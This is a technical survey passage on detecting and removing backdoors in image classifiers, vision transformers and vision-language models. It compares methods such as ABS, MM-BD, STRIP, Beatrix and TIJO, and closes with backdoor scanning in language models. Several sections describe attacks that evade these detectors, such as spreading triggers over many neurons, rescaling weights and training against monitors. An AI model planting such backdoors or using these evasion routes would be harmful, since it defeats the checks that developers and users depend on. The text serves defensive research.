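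The paper's main detection rates of over 90% are averages of these success rates, not shares of models that ABS classified correctly, so its comparison with Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch for each label, is less direct than it looks. On the CIFAR-10 and road-sign models that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, Neural Cleanse found 60% to 78% of the pixel-trigger backdoors when given the whole training set and 7% to 33% when given one image per class. The triggers covered about 6% of the image, near the size at which Neural Cleanse starts to fail. ABS doesn't compare patch sizes between labels, so it could rebuild working patches for triggers covering up to 25% of the image if the defender allowed a mask at least that large.

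The running time of ABS depends mainly on the number of neurons, not the number of classes. ABS scanned a face recogniser that distinguishes 2,622 people in about five hours, whereas Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from the Caffe Model Zoo, 15 that estimate age and 15 that classify gender. For one age model, ABS built a patch that put 88% of test images in the 25–32 group. The next highest figure among the age models was 57%. Nobody established whether someone had tampered with the model or it had learned a bad shortcut.

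### Spreading the backdoor over many neurons

ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. If neuron 4 in the worked example is instead split into ten identical copies, each with a tenth of its outgoing weights, the network's scores stay the same. But one copy alone now has to reach about 15.4 to make the network classify a picture of A as T, and the patch only raises it to 4, so each copy looks like a much weaker candidate. The second stage of ABS can still expose them, because a patch that strongly activates one copy also activates the other nine.

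Liu and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind. Each added a penalty to the training loss, based on either the variation between neurons in the same layer, the average difference between activations with and without the trigger, or the largest such difference. They increased the penalty until clean accuracy fell by more than three points or the penalised quantity was close to zero. The triggers still worked every time. ABS detected all the resulting models, but it had to build patches for the top 40 candidates instead of the top ten.

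That is good evidence that ABS works against these three penalties, but weaker evidence that it works against a determined attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor could require several neurons to interact, so that no single neuron raises the target class's score alone. ABS can stimulate groups of neurons, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

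ABS also makes errors when it looks for backdoors limited to one source class. In a model with ten such backdoors, each turning one CIFAR-10 class into the next, it found nine. In a clean model, it built a patch that worked on every test image, again for the deer class, because a patch is easier to find when it only has to fool one class.

### Disturbing all the neurons at once

BAN, the 2024 method of Xu and colleagues, doesn't pick out single neurons. It multiplies the weights of each neuron by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and chooses the changes that do most damage on clean images:

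maximise L((1 + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b), with every change no larger than ε

L is the average loss on a small clean dataset, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and ε is 0.3 for CIFAR-10 models. The search takes 30 steps up the gradient from a random start.

Changing weights and biases can set off a backdoor without the patch, as the chequerboard filter described earlier shows. The filter normally responds only to the exact pattern. If its weights grow by 30% and its bias shrinks by 30%, it also responds to patterns with one or two wrong pixels and to more regions of ordinary images. Such changes cause errors across the classes in a clean model, but many of the errors in a backdoored model lead to the target class. In one test, a small network without convolutional layers assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class when it was backdoored and 419 when it was clean.

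The noise alone gave very different results from one run to the next, so BAN adds a second step. It learns a mask m over the features g(x) that enter the final layer f_L, by minimising

L(f_L(g(x)⊙m), y) − L(f_L(g(x)⊙(1 − m)), y) + λ₁‖m‖₁

where y is the correct label. The first two terms put the features that support the right answer inside the mask and leave the others outside. BAN then runs the disturbed network on only the features outside the mask and checks whether its answers pile up in one class.

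The last term keeps the mask from covering everything. BTI-DBF, an earlier method that splits the features in a similar way, lacks this term and recognised only five of 20 models with a BadNets patch. After Xu and colleagues added the term, it recognised 18. The weight λ₁ has to be set carefully, because raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 in their CIFAR-10 example shrank the mask from 7,898 to 597, out of a maximum of 8,192.

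The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, combined over three architectures. Each column covers 60 models, and BTI-DBF is the improved version.

| Method | BadNets patch, found | Different pattern for each image, found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 37 | 10 |
| BTI-DBF | 53 | 54 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 59 | 0 |

On ordinary patches, BAN beats Neural Cleanse by only three models out of 60. Its main advantage is that it also works on other triggers. FeatureRE's figures probably understate its performance, since Xu and colleagues couldn't get it to work with its default settings and loosened its limits.

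BAN doesn't repeat its search for each class, so it took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model and 19 minutes on one with 200 ImageNet classes. Xu and colleagues report that it also withstands two attacks that blur the difference between clean and triggered features. Neither attack was designed against BAN, so these results don't show what an attacker could do by training the network to tolerate the kind of noise BAN uses.

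### The largest possible margin

BAN still needs some clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, need none, because they look for the input that makes the network most certain of each class. Let g_c(x) be the score of class c before softmax. For every class, they estimate the maximum margin

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − the highest score among the other classes]

where x can be any combination of permitted pixel values, whether or not it looks like a picture. The search follows the gradient from 30 random starting images and keeps the best result.

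The worked example suggests why the target class, T, should stand out. For a genuine picture of T, the margin over the next-highest class is 4.6. If an input contains both the features of T and the patch, its activations are about (0.2, 0.3, 4, 4) and the margin is 14.4. For classes A and B, the only evidence comes from their own features.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues give a short argument for a network that is linear in its pixels. Suppose the network classifies all its training images, clean and poisoned, with a margin of at least τ. A clean image x of source class s then satisfies (w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ, where w_c holds the weights of class c and t is the target class. With the trigger v added, it satisfies (w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ. Adding the two inequalities gives

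(w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ

so the trigger alone must favour the target over the source class by twice the ordinary margin. But this sets only a minimum for the target class. Nothing in the argument stops a clean class from having an even larger maximum margin, so whether the target class stands out in practice is a question for experiments.

To judge whether the largest margin is unusual, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. If H is the fraction of that distribution below the largest margin and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

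1 − H^(K−1)

The exponent is needed because the largest of several numbers is bound to be fairly high. With ten classes, H = 0.99 gives a p-value of 0.09, and H = 0.999 gives 0.009. MM-BD flags a model when the p-value is below 0.05.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with earlier detectors on models with a BadNets patch. A detection counted only if it identified the correct target class. Each group had 30 models, except the TinyImageNet groups, which had ten each.

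| Models | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch works on any class, found | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one source class, found | 93% | 47% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100, any class, found | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, ten source classes, found | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, clean models flagged | 43% | 7% | 13% |
| TinyImageNet, clean models flagged | 70% | 10% | 0% |

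ABS did far worse here than in its developers' tests, mostly where the patch worked on only some classes. We would expect this because ABS looks for neurons that have the same effect on every image. Neural Cleanse found most of the backdoors, but it also flagged so many clean models that a buyer could make little use of its alarms.

MM-BD flagged more clean CIFAR-10 models than the 5% its threshold implies, probably because nine margins are too few to fit a distribution reliably. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed these false alarms and still caught 82% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, compared with 91% at 0.05. A clean model can also have one unusually large margin if its training set has far more images of one class than of the others. When every class is a target, no normal classes remain for comparison, so the defender has to take a threshold from other models.

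An attacker who controls training can defeat the test. Wang, Xiang and colleagues added the target class's maximum margin to the training loss, and in a stronger version also rewarded large margins for the other classes. The stronger attack produced a model with 88.8% clean accuracy and an ASR of 96%, and MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34. Clean accuracy was two or three points lower than for ordinary backdoored models. One pass of this training took almost 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for a complete ordinary training run. Eleven hours is not long for someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a widely used model, though the researchers present the time as an obstacle.

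### Reading the weights alone

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's weights without running any input through the network. According to Reese and colleagues, teams in the TrojAI programme tried several versions, including using statistics of the weights and training a network to learn useful features of them.

In the basic version, the defender needs a set of clean and backdoored reference models. She summarises each layer's weights by a few numbers, such as their mean, spread and largest values, and trains a classifier on these summaries to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The summaries should not depend on the order of the neurons, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. The singular values of a weight matrix don't depend on this order, and they measure how much the matrix stretches its input along different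 directions. A backdoor adds a strong path from the patch's direction to the target class's direction, which can raise the largest singular value. In the worked example, the largest singular value of the output weights is 2.45, but it would be 1.61 without neuron 4.

A simpler test uses only the output layer. The defender adds up the weights leading to each class and looks for a class with an unusually large sum. In the example, the sums are 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 3.3 for T.

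This test relies on a property of ReLU, the non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Behind a ReLU layer, every penultimate activation a_j is zero or positive. The training step described earlier, which adds η(1 − p_T)a to the weights of T for an image labelled T, can therefore only raise those weights. It raises their sum by

η(1 − p_T) Σ a_j

The same step lowers the sums of the other classes. Each clean class receives upward steps from its own images and downward steps from images of other classes, and these roughly balance if the classes are the same size. The target class T also receives upward steps from the poisoned images, and clean images hardly reverse the part of those steps that changes the weights from patch-sensitive neurons. If activations could be negative, the network could represent the patch with a large negative activation and connect it to T with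 a negative weight, which would lower T's sum instead.

An attacker can disguise the sum by rescaling neuron 4 as described earlier, this time dividing its outgoing weights by ten and multiplying its incoming weights by ten. The network's scores stay the same, but the sums become 1.65 for A, 1.45 for B and 1.5 for T, so the target class no longer stands out. A defender can undo this by rescaling every neuron to a common size before comparing the sums. A class with many more training images than the others may also have a large sum without any backdoor.

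Weight analysis is fast. Reese and colleagues report that it takes little compute and is best suited to small models with a reference set available. They found it much less effective on large, complex networks, where the backdoor's effect on the weights is no longer statistically significant. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If ordinary weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum is about 2.3 for 512 weights and 6.4 for 4,096. A backdoor that adds 5 to the sum then shifts it by 2.2 standard deviations in the first case but only 0.8 in the second.

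A large reference set doesn't necessarily help. Training many models of the same size and kind as the suspect one can cost more than training a replacement, and a classifier may learn incidental features of its reference models (detector overfitting) instead of signs of a backdoor. Weight analysis also returns only a score, which gives the seller nothing to check. Trigger inversion produces a patch, so a buyer who rejects a model can show the seller that the patch changes the label. Reese and colleagues consider inversion the more powerful approach, and arguably the programme's most successful one, particularly as the models grew larger.

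### Deleting the dormant neurons

If a backdoor had its own neurons, which stayed inactive on clean images, a defender could remove it without finding the trigger. Fine-Pruning, which two of the BadNets researchers helped develop in 2018, relies on this idea. The defender records each neuron's average activation on clean images and deletes the least active neurons until accuracy falls by a preset amount, then briefly trains the network on clean images to recover the lost accuracy. In the worked example, deleting neuron 4 would remove the backdoor completely without affecting the classification of clean images.

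Wang, Xiang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 500 clean images per class. For BadNets patches that worked on any class, average ASR fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at 91.6%. For patches of a single colour, ASR fell from 98.4% to 86.9%. They suggest that the backdoor may not have neurons reserved for it, which is consistent with the hybrid neurons that Cheng and colleagues describe in *UNIT*.

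Results from their own repair method support this explanation. Like *UNIT*, it caps each neuron's activation as tightly as accuracy on clean images allows. With 20 clean images per class, it cut ASR on the same BadNets models to 1.8% and left clean accuracy at 90.6%. The neurons that carried the patch's signal were evidently useful for ordinary images too, but only at lower activations.

Results differed for a faint chessboard pattern covering the whole picture. Activation limits set with 20 images per class left its ASR at 99.5%, because the pattern raises activations only slightly above their ordinary range. Fine-Pruning lowered the average ASR to 52%, but the spread was so wide that it must have nearly eliminated the backdoor in some models and hardly affected it in others. MM-BD still detected 90% of the models with this trigger, so a backdoor can distort the network's scores while leaving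 individual activations almost normal.

Other researchers also pruned neurons but chose them differently. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) looked at the activation map of each convolutional filter, which records its response at every position in the image. A backdoor changes the map's largest value much more than its overall size. Suppose a filter responds with 0.5 at all 64 positions on a clean image, but with 10 at one position and 0 everywhere else when a small patch is present. The total falls from 32 to 10 while the maximum rises from 0.5 to 10, so averaging over positions can miss a strong response to a patch. Pruning by the maximum reduced ASR in their experiments and kept accuracy on clean images high.

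Adversarial Neuron Pruning, published in 2021, deletes neurons according to how the network reacts to disturbances like those in BAN. In tests by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR for a BadNets patch from 99.4% to 2.1% and clean accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.2%. It barely worked against a blended noise pattern, leaving ASR at 97.2%. Training the network on clean images while BAN's noise disturbed its weights reduced ASR to 2.0% for the patch and 1.0% for the blended pattern, and lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. Ordinary training on the same clean images left the patch working 88% of the time, because the backdoor stays inactive without the noise or the trigger and training has no error to correct.

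## Recognising a triggered input while the model is running

When an attacker uses the patch on a deployed model, the defender receives an image containing the real trigger, which she could not get by inspecting the finished model. Trigger inversion has to search for a patch that works. In the worked example, neuron 4 stays near 0.1 on ten thousand clean images and jumps to 4 on the triggered one. The defender can also blend the triggered image with other pictures or paint over parts of it, and check whether the model still gives the same label.

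A monitor of this kind checks individual inputs, so it can't certify that a model has no backdoor. Before release, the defender has only clean images to run through it, and a backdoored model may raise no more alarms on those than a clean one. A year without alarms after release is also weak evidence that the model is clean, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet. An alarm is evidence of a backdoor, but the attacker may need only one triggered input to go undetected.

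Some monitors work only after the attack has succeeded repeatedly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that SCAn, which splits each class's activations into two groups, needs about 50 triggered images before it reliably detects more. An intruder could have passed a face-recognition lock dozens of times by then.

### Blending the input with other pictures

A patch that overrides any picture should also override a mixture of two pictures. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turn this into a test. The defender draws N clean images at random from a held-out set, blends each one with the incoming image and runs the N blends through the model. She then computes the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how undecided the model is:

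H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i}

Here y_{n,i} is the probability the model gives to class i for blend n. If H falls below a boundary, she treats the input as triggered. To set the boundary, she runs clean images through the same procedure, fits a bell curve to their entropies and picks the value below which, say, 1% of them should fall.

Suppose a model with three classes gives three blends of a clean picture the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The entropies are 1.36, 0.57 and 1.30 bits, and their average is 1.08 bits. If the picture carries the patch, the model might give every blend a probability of 0.99 for class T and 0.005 for each of the other two classes. Each entropy is then 0.09 bits, and so is the average.

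The formula doesn't directly measure whether the label changes from one blend to the next. If the model gave each blend a different label with 99% confidence, the average would also be 0.09. The test depends on the model being undecided about blends of ordinary pictures, and some models are less undecided than others. Clean images averaged 0.97 bits in one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models but only 0.20 in a digit recogniser, which left less room for a boundary between clean and triggered images.

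Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 blends per image. With the boundary set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or German road signs. On digits it missed none with a heart-shaped trigger and 1.85% with a small white square. The overall miss rate of under 1% in the paper's abstract is therefore an average, which the white square exceeded. Trigger size mattered little. A faint cartoon covering the whole picture also produced no errors, although the lowest entropy for a clean image (0.0035) was only slightly above the highest for a triggered one (0.0024).

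STRIP needs clean images, which can be unlabelled, and a model that returns probabilities. On road signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying the image. The same idea works for other kinds of input if the defender disturbs them differently, for example by replacing random words in a text. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) develops this general version.

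The test is weak against backdoors that respond to the patch only on certain source classes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Blending probably weakens the source-class features that such a backdoor also requires. An attacker can also train the network to evade the test. Gao and colleagues tried this by blending triggered pictures with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training set. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered and clean inputs had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean inputs had risen above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A buyer could notice this before release using only clean images. They tried only one version of this attack, and randomising fewer labels might keep the entropies closer to normal.

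### Finding the region that decides the label

A defender can also look for the part of the picture responsible for the label. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, do this with Grad-CAM, a technique that draws a heat map of the regions supporting a class. Grad-CAM takes each activation map A_k in the network's last pooling layer and averages the gradient of the class's score over all positions in that map. This average, α_k, becomes the map's weight:

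heat map = φ(Σ_k α_k A_k)

where φ replaces negative numbers with zero. SentiNet keeps the area where the heat map exceeds 15% of its maximum. In a photograph of a person wearing a trigger sticker, this area may include the face as well as the sticker, so SentiNet also draws heat maps for other classes that parts of the picture suggest, and subtracts them.

Next, SentiNet pastes the region on 100 clean images and counts how many receive the suspicious label. Because a large region can change labels by hiding the object underneath, SentiNet also fills the same area with noise and records the model's confidence. If the region changes most labels but noise in its place leaves confidence high, the region is probably a patch. The normal range for both numbers comes from clean images, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

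On a face recogniser backdoored with the Trojan Attack, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the triggered images that fooled the model and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. It did much worse on Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector with the flower trigger, catching 85% of successful attacks and flagging 19 of 145 harmless signs (13.1%). Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarse 12-by-12 heat map whose regions included unrelated parts of the picture.

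They also filmed a banana next to a printed adversarial patch, which fooled a model nobody had tampered with. SentiNet caught the patch in 93.7% of frames and raised false alarms on 9.8% of frames without it. Adversarial patches resemble backdoor triggers, which causes a lot of trouble when inspecting a finished model but is harmless when checking inputs, because either one is a good reason to reject the input.

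SentiNet needs the network's gradients and activation maps as well as clean images. Chou and colleagues reported a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image on the hardware of the time. When they altered an adversarial patch to shrink its heat map, the patch also became less effective. However, they could change only the patch, whereas someone planting a backdoor also controls how the network learns to respond to it.

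*Februus* (2019) removes the suspect region and restores the image before classification, so the user gets an answer instead of a rejection. Its developers report that it needs no labelled data and that it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets, without reducing performance on the restored images.

### Repainting one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines localisation and repair in TRIM, a method that needs no access to the model's internals and no clean images. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the picture into regions. TRIM sets aside any region larger than a quarter of the image, because it is probably the main object or the background. It repaints each remaining region separately and runs the protected model on the edited picture. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally,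 it repaints all the marked regions in the original picture and returns the model's label for the result.

TRIM stores a numerical description of each region it has tested. If a region in a later image is similar enough to a stored one, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 images, only 10% of regions in CIFAR-10 images and 28% in images from ten ImageNet classes still needed repainting.

| Data and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
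|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.2% | 3.3% | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, patch, poisoned images correctly labelled | 99.0% | 1.2% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two triggers | 91.6% | 3.5% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, different pattern for each image | 98.1% | 16.3% | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patch | 96.0% | 6.0% | 85.1% | 78.7% |

The paper's headline ASR of 1.16% (second row) came with a loss of almost ten points in clean accuracy. Some other experiments gave even lower rates, including 0.55% for a 7-by-7-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, but in that experiment clean accuracy was five points higher with TRIM than without it. Repainting parts of clean images is unlikely to cause such a gain, so small differences between these results deserve little weight.

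Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that testing one region at a time can fail when a picture contains several triggers. If either of two stickers is enough to produce the target label, repainting one doesn't change the label, so TRIM marks neither. The two-trigger row shows that this didn't happen often in their test, but an attacker could choose stickers of equal strength. SentiNet, whose heat map covers the whole picture, found both patches 97.4% of the time when Chou and colleagues used two adversarial patches at once. TRIM also never tests a trigger whose region covers more than a quarter of the image.

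Reusing verdicts can reduce accuracy on clean pictures if the matching is too loose. In one ImageNet experiment, lowering the similarity required for a match from 0.95 to 0.80 cut clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, presumably because harmless regions were matched to a trigger and given its verdict. Running time depends on the tools. Repainting with an image-generating diffusion model takes about seven seconds per ImageNet picture. Simple repainting, which fills a region with colours from its surroundings, takes about four milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture, plus 0.02 to 0.5 seconds for segmentation.

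### When a small real object decides the label

These methods look for a small region that determines the label, but part of a real object can do that too. A 30 km/h sign differs from an 80 km/h sign by one digit. Painting over the 3 could easily change the label, and TRIM would then treat the digit as a trigger and remove it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy recognise that removing relevant content can change a label, but skipping large regions protects only large objects. In their demonstration, a trigger on a stop sign made the model classify it as "turn left", and repainting the letters one by one didn't change that label. This is expected while the trigger is still there, so the demonstration doesn't test whether TRIM would remove a digit that determines the correct label.

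STRIP is likely to flag a clean image by mistake when an object stands out enough to remain obvious in every blend. SentiNet's pasting test is less prone to this mistake, because a small real object rarely changes the label of an unrelated scene. The test is less reliable when all the pictures are similar. For example, a 3 pasted over the first digit of an 80 km/h sign correctly changes its label to 30 km/h.

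The consequences of an alarm depend on how the defence responds. STRIP and SentiNet flag the image, which a person can then examine, whereas TRIM and Februus alter it and return an answer that may be wrong. For example, the repair might remove the first digit from the picture of the speed limit sign.

### Comparing activations with those of clean inputs

Beatrix, the method of Ma and colleagues, reads the activations directly and doesn't need to find a region. It compares how strongly different filters respond in the same places. Let v be a table with one row for each of a layer's n filters and one column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix is

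G = vvᵀ

Entry G_ij of the Gram matrix is the product of the responses of filters i and j at each position, summed over all positions. Suppose that on ordinary images of class T one filter responds (1, 1, 0, 0) over four positions and another responds (0, 0, 1, 1), so their entry is 0. If a triggered image makes both respond (1, 1, 0, 0), the entry becomes 2, although neither filter's average response has changed.

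Beatrix also uses higher orders, raising every activation to the power p before multiplying and then taking the p-th root of the sum, which emphasises peaks. The earlier example filter responds with 0.5 at 64 positions on a clean image and with 10 at a single position when the patch is present. Its diagonal entry in G rises from 16 to 100, about sixfold. At order 4 it rises from 0.71 to 100, or 141-fold. Ma and colleagues found no further benefit beyond the fourth order.

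The defender calculates these entries for about 30 clean images per class and records the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of each. For a new input, Beatrix checks which entries lie more than ten MADs from their medians for the class the model predicted. It measures how far each one exceeds that limit and averages the result over all entries. The method still worked when up to five of the 30 supposedly clean images carried the trigger.

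Ma and colleagues compared four monitors on German road signs, using 4,000 test images for each kind of trigger, half of which contained the trigger. The false-alarm column is calculated from the precision they report. All four monitors need some clean images.

| Monitor | What it reads | Fixed patches caught | Harmless images flagged | Per-image triggers caught | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
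| STRIP | Class probabilities | 86.7% | 1.9% | 23.0% | 0.04 s |
| SentiNet | Gradients and activation maps | 91.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.11 s |
| SCAn | Activations | 88.0% | 4.5% | 83.3% | 13.58 s |
| Beatrix | Activations | 99.8% | 3.7% | 99.8% | 0.00004 s |

STRIP missed 13% of the fixed patches here but none in Gao and colleagues' road-sign test. The two tests used different networks and triggers, and researchers promoting a new method have little incentive to tune an older one. Even so, the gap shows that an error rate measured on one model may poorly predict the rate on another. Beatrix caught more patches than STRIP but also raised about twice as many false alarms, so part of its advantage could come from a threshold that flags inputs more readily. The threshold can't explain the difference on triggers that change with every image. Each of those triggers works only on its own image, so the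 blending and pasting tests have nothing consistent to detect.

Beatrix is fast because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. It also makes different mistakes. It might flag an unusual picture of a familiar object, but it doesn't flag a small digit that determines the model's answer if that digit appears in ordinary images of the class. On a speech recogniser whose trigger was a twentieth of a second of noise, Beatrix caught 77.5% of triggered recordings at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

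An attacker who controls training can weaken Beatrix considerably. Ma and colleagues used triggers that vary from image to image and added a penalty that pulls the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty left the ASR at 94.6% and clean accuracy at 89.8%, about four points below the same attack without the penalty. Beatrix then caught only 51.7% of triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate. Doubling the penalty cut detection to 14% but also lowered clean accuracy to 69.5%, which a buyer would notice. On road signs, the moderate penalty lowered clean accuracy by more than five points, and Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images.

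## Patch triggers in transformers and vision-language models

Most experiments behind these detectors used convolutional networks. Each filter in such a network covers a small area, so information from distant parts of a picture comes together only after several layers. In a transformer, attention lets any part of the input affect any other part within a single layer. A defender can therefore inspect the attention weights as well as the activations of single neurons.

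### How a trigger can capture attention

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square tiles and turns each tile into a vector called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with tiles of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens. Many designs add a class token, whose final vector determines the label. In each layer, every token i produces three vectors from learned weights: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight that token i gives to token j is

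A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Token i then receives the sum of all the values v_j, each multiplied by A_ij. The weights for each token add up to 1, so attention that one tile gains is attention that the others lose. A layer usually has several sets of these weights, called heads, working in parallel.

Suppose the class token's score q · k / √d is 0 for each of the 196 tiles. Ignoring its attention to itself, the class token then gives each tile 1/196 of its attention, or about 0.5%. If a trigger fills one tile and raises that tile's score to 8, the tile's share becomes 2,981 / (2,981 + 195), or about 94%. The other 195 tiles, which show the object to be classified, share the remaining 6%.

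In the first layer, the trigger's attention score doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and a tile that the trigger fills always contains the same pixels, so the query and the key are both fixed. Training can raise this score for the same reason it strengthens a backdoor neuron. In later layers, the tokens carry information from one another, which allows the network to respond to the patch only when the picture shows a particular class.

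A defender can measure the concentration by the entropy of the attention weights, which falls from 7.6 bits to 0.8 in the example. Researchers call it attention collapse when attention concentrates like this on an area unrelated to the task. A developer who fine-tunes a vision-language model on outside images could compute the entropy for every training image and look for a separate group with low entropy, much as activation clustering looks for a separate group of activations.

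Low attention entropy is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because a lone bird in an empty sky may also take most of the attention. A backdoor can also work without low entropy. With a score of 3, the trigger tile gets only 9% of the attention, but if its value vector is ten times as long as the others, it still contributes at least as much as all the other tiles together. The backdoor is then visible in the activations, while the attention map looks fairly ordinary.

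The trigger's position also matters. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels fits exactly into one tile at 196 of its 43,681 possible positions. Anywhere else, it overlaps two or four tiles that also contain parts of the picture. An attacker who pastes the trigger digitally can always choose an aligned position. A sticker on a real object won't stay aligned, so the network has to recognise many different fragments of it.

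Comparing average activations with and without the trigger, as in the earlier experiments, can also show the layer at which a vision transformer's activations begin to differ. Researchers still know little about how these networks detect a trigger and pass the signal on, and defences designed for vision transformers have proved fragile even against standard backdoor attacks.

### Triggers split between a picture and a question

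An attacker can split the trigger between the image and the text when a model takes both. In visual question answering, the user supplies a photograph and a question about it, and the model picks an answer from a fixed list. A dual-key backdoor activates only when the photograph contains the attacker's patch and the question contains the attacker's word. A defender who finds the patch but tests it with ordinary questions therefore won't activate the backdoor.

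In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) search for the image and question halves of the trigger together. They tested the method on TrojVQA, a public collection of over 800 clean and backdoored models with ten architectures. In these models, an object detector proposes boxes in the photograph and describes each with a feature vector. A second network combines these vectors with the question. The attacker tampers only with the second network, so the defender can trust the object detector.

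Optimising the pixels of a trial patch and the words of a trial phrase at the same time fails because the object detector may not put a box around the patch, and the second network then receives no information about it. Sur and colleagues tried forcing the detector to include a box there, but the search still failed. A patch of random pixels may produce no useful features, which leaves almost no gradient for improving it.

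TIJO therefore skips the pixels and searches for a feature vector to add to the boxes. It minimises the average loss for a chosen answer ỹ:

ℓ(ỹ, f(question with trial word, box features + trial vector))

TIJO can adjust the features smoothly, but it has to replace one whole word with another. To choose a new word, it computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the current word's embedding, the vector that represents the word in the network. For each word w in the vocabulary, (e_w − e_current) · g estimates how much the loss would change if w replaced the current word, and TIJO picks the word with the lowest value. It repeats the search for every possible answer and keeps the lowest loss it finds. A simple classifier, fitted to models known to be clean or backdoored, then flags the model as backdoored if that loss is low enough.

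The table gives the AUC of each method. The solid patch is a plain coloured one, and the last column combines solid patches with patches the attacker optimised.

| Method | Solid patch alone | Word alone | Patch and word both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Neural Cleanse (searches images) | 0.59 | – | 0.50 |
| TABOR (searches images) | 0.98 | – | 0.48 |
| DBS (searches text) | – | 0.89 | 0.48 |
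| TIJO, image features only | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, words only | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, both | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Reese and colleagues, whose programme helped to fund the work, summarise the result as a rise in AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The 0.6 is the AUC for weight analysis, which doesn't search for a trigger. Earlier trigger searches did no better than chance on dual-key backdoors, so the gain from searching for both halves is larger than that rise. The failure was clearest for TABOR, which was nearly perfect when the patch worked alone.

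Searching only the image features still gave an AUC of 0.67 on dual-key models. Backdoored models of some architectures evidently reacted partly to the patch without the trigger word. Optimised patches were harder to detect than solid ones, with the joint search reaching an AUC of 0.86 on optimised patches and 0.97 on solid ones.

TIJO works much better when it adds the trial vector to all 36 boxes (AUC 0.92) than when it adds it only to the box that the object detector ranked highest (0.72). However, a vector added to every box is more powerful than any real sticker, and the joint search often found combinations that changed the answers of clean models too. Judging models by the success rate of the recovered trigger therefore gave an AUC of only 0.53, so the method has to rely on the loss. Some clean models also had a loss close to zero, which Sur and colleagues attribute to natural backdoors,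 and three of the ten architectures were especially prone to this.

A feature vector isn't a trigger anyone could put in a photograph, so Sur and colleagues add a step that optimises a patch of 64 by 64 pixels until its box features match the recovered vector. For the optimised triggers, the resulting patch looked similar to the attacker's. They leave to future work the question of how TIJO performs against an attacker who trains the model to evade it.

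They also argue that the multi-domain version of STRIP would fail on dual-key triggers because it handles one kind of input at a time. They did not test this, and the conclusion is doubtful. An attack input contains both halves of the trigger, and blending the photograph with other pictures leaves the question intact. If the patch survives the blending, the answer should stay the same.

### The attention pattern in language models

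Language models are a useful comparison because their triggers are already strings of tokens, so a trigger phrase is like an image patch that always fits exactly into the model's tiles. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner developed at Microsoft for models whose weights are available. They cite earlier work on abnormal attention in backdoored BERT models, an older family of text models, and look for a similar signal in models that generate text.

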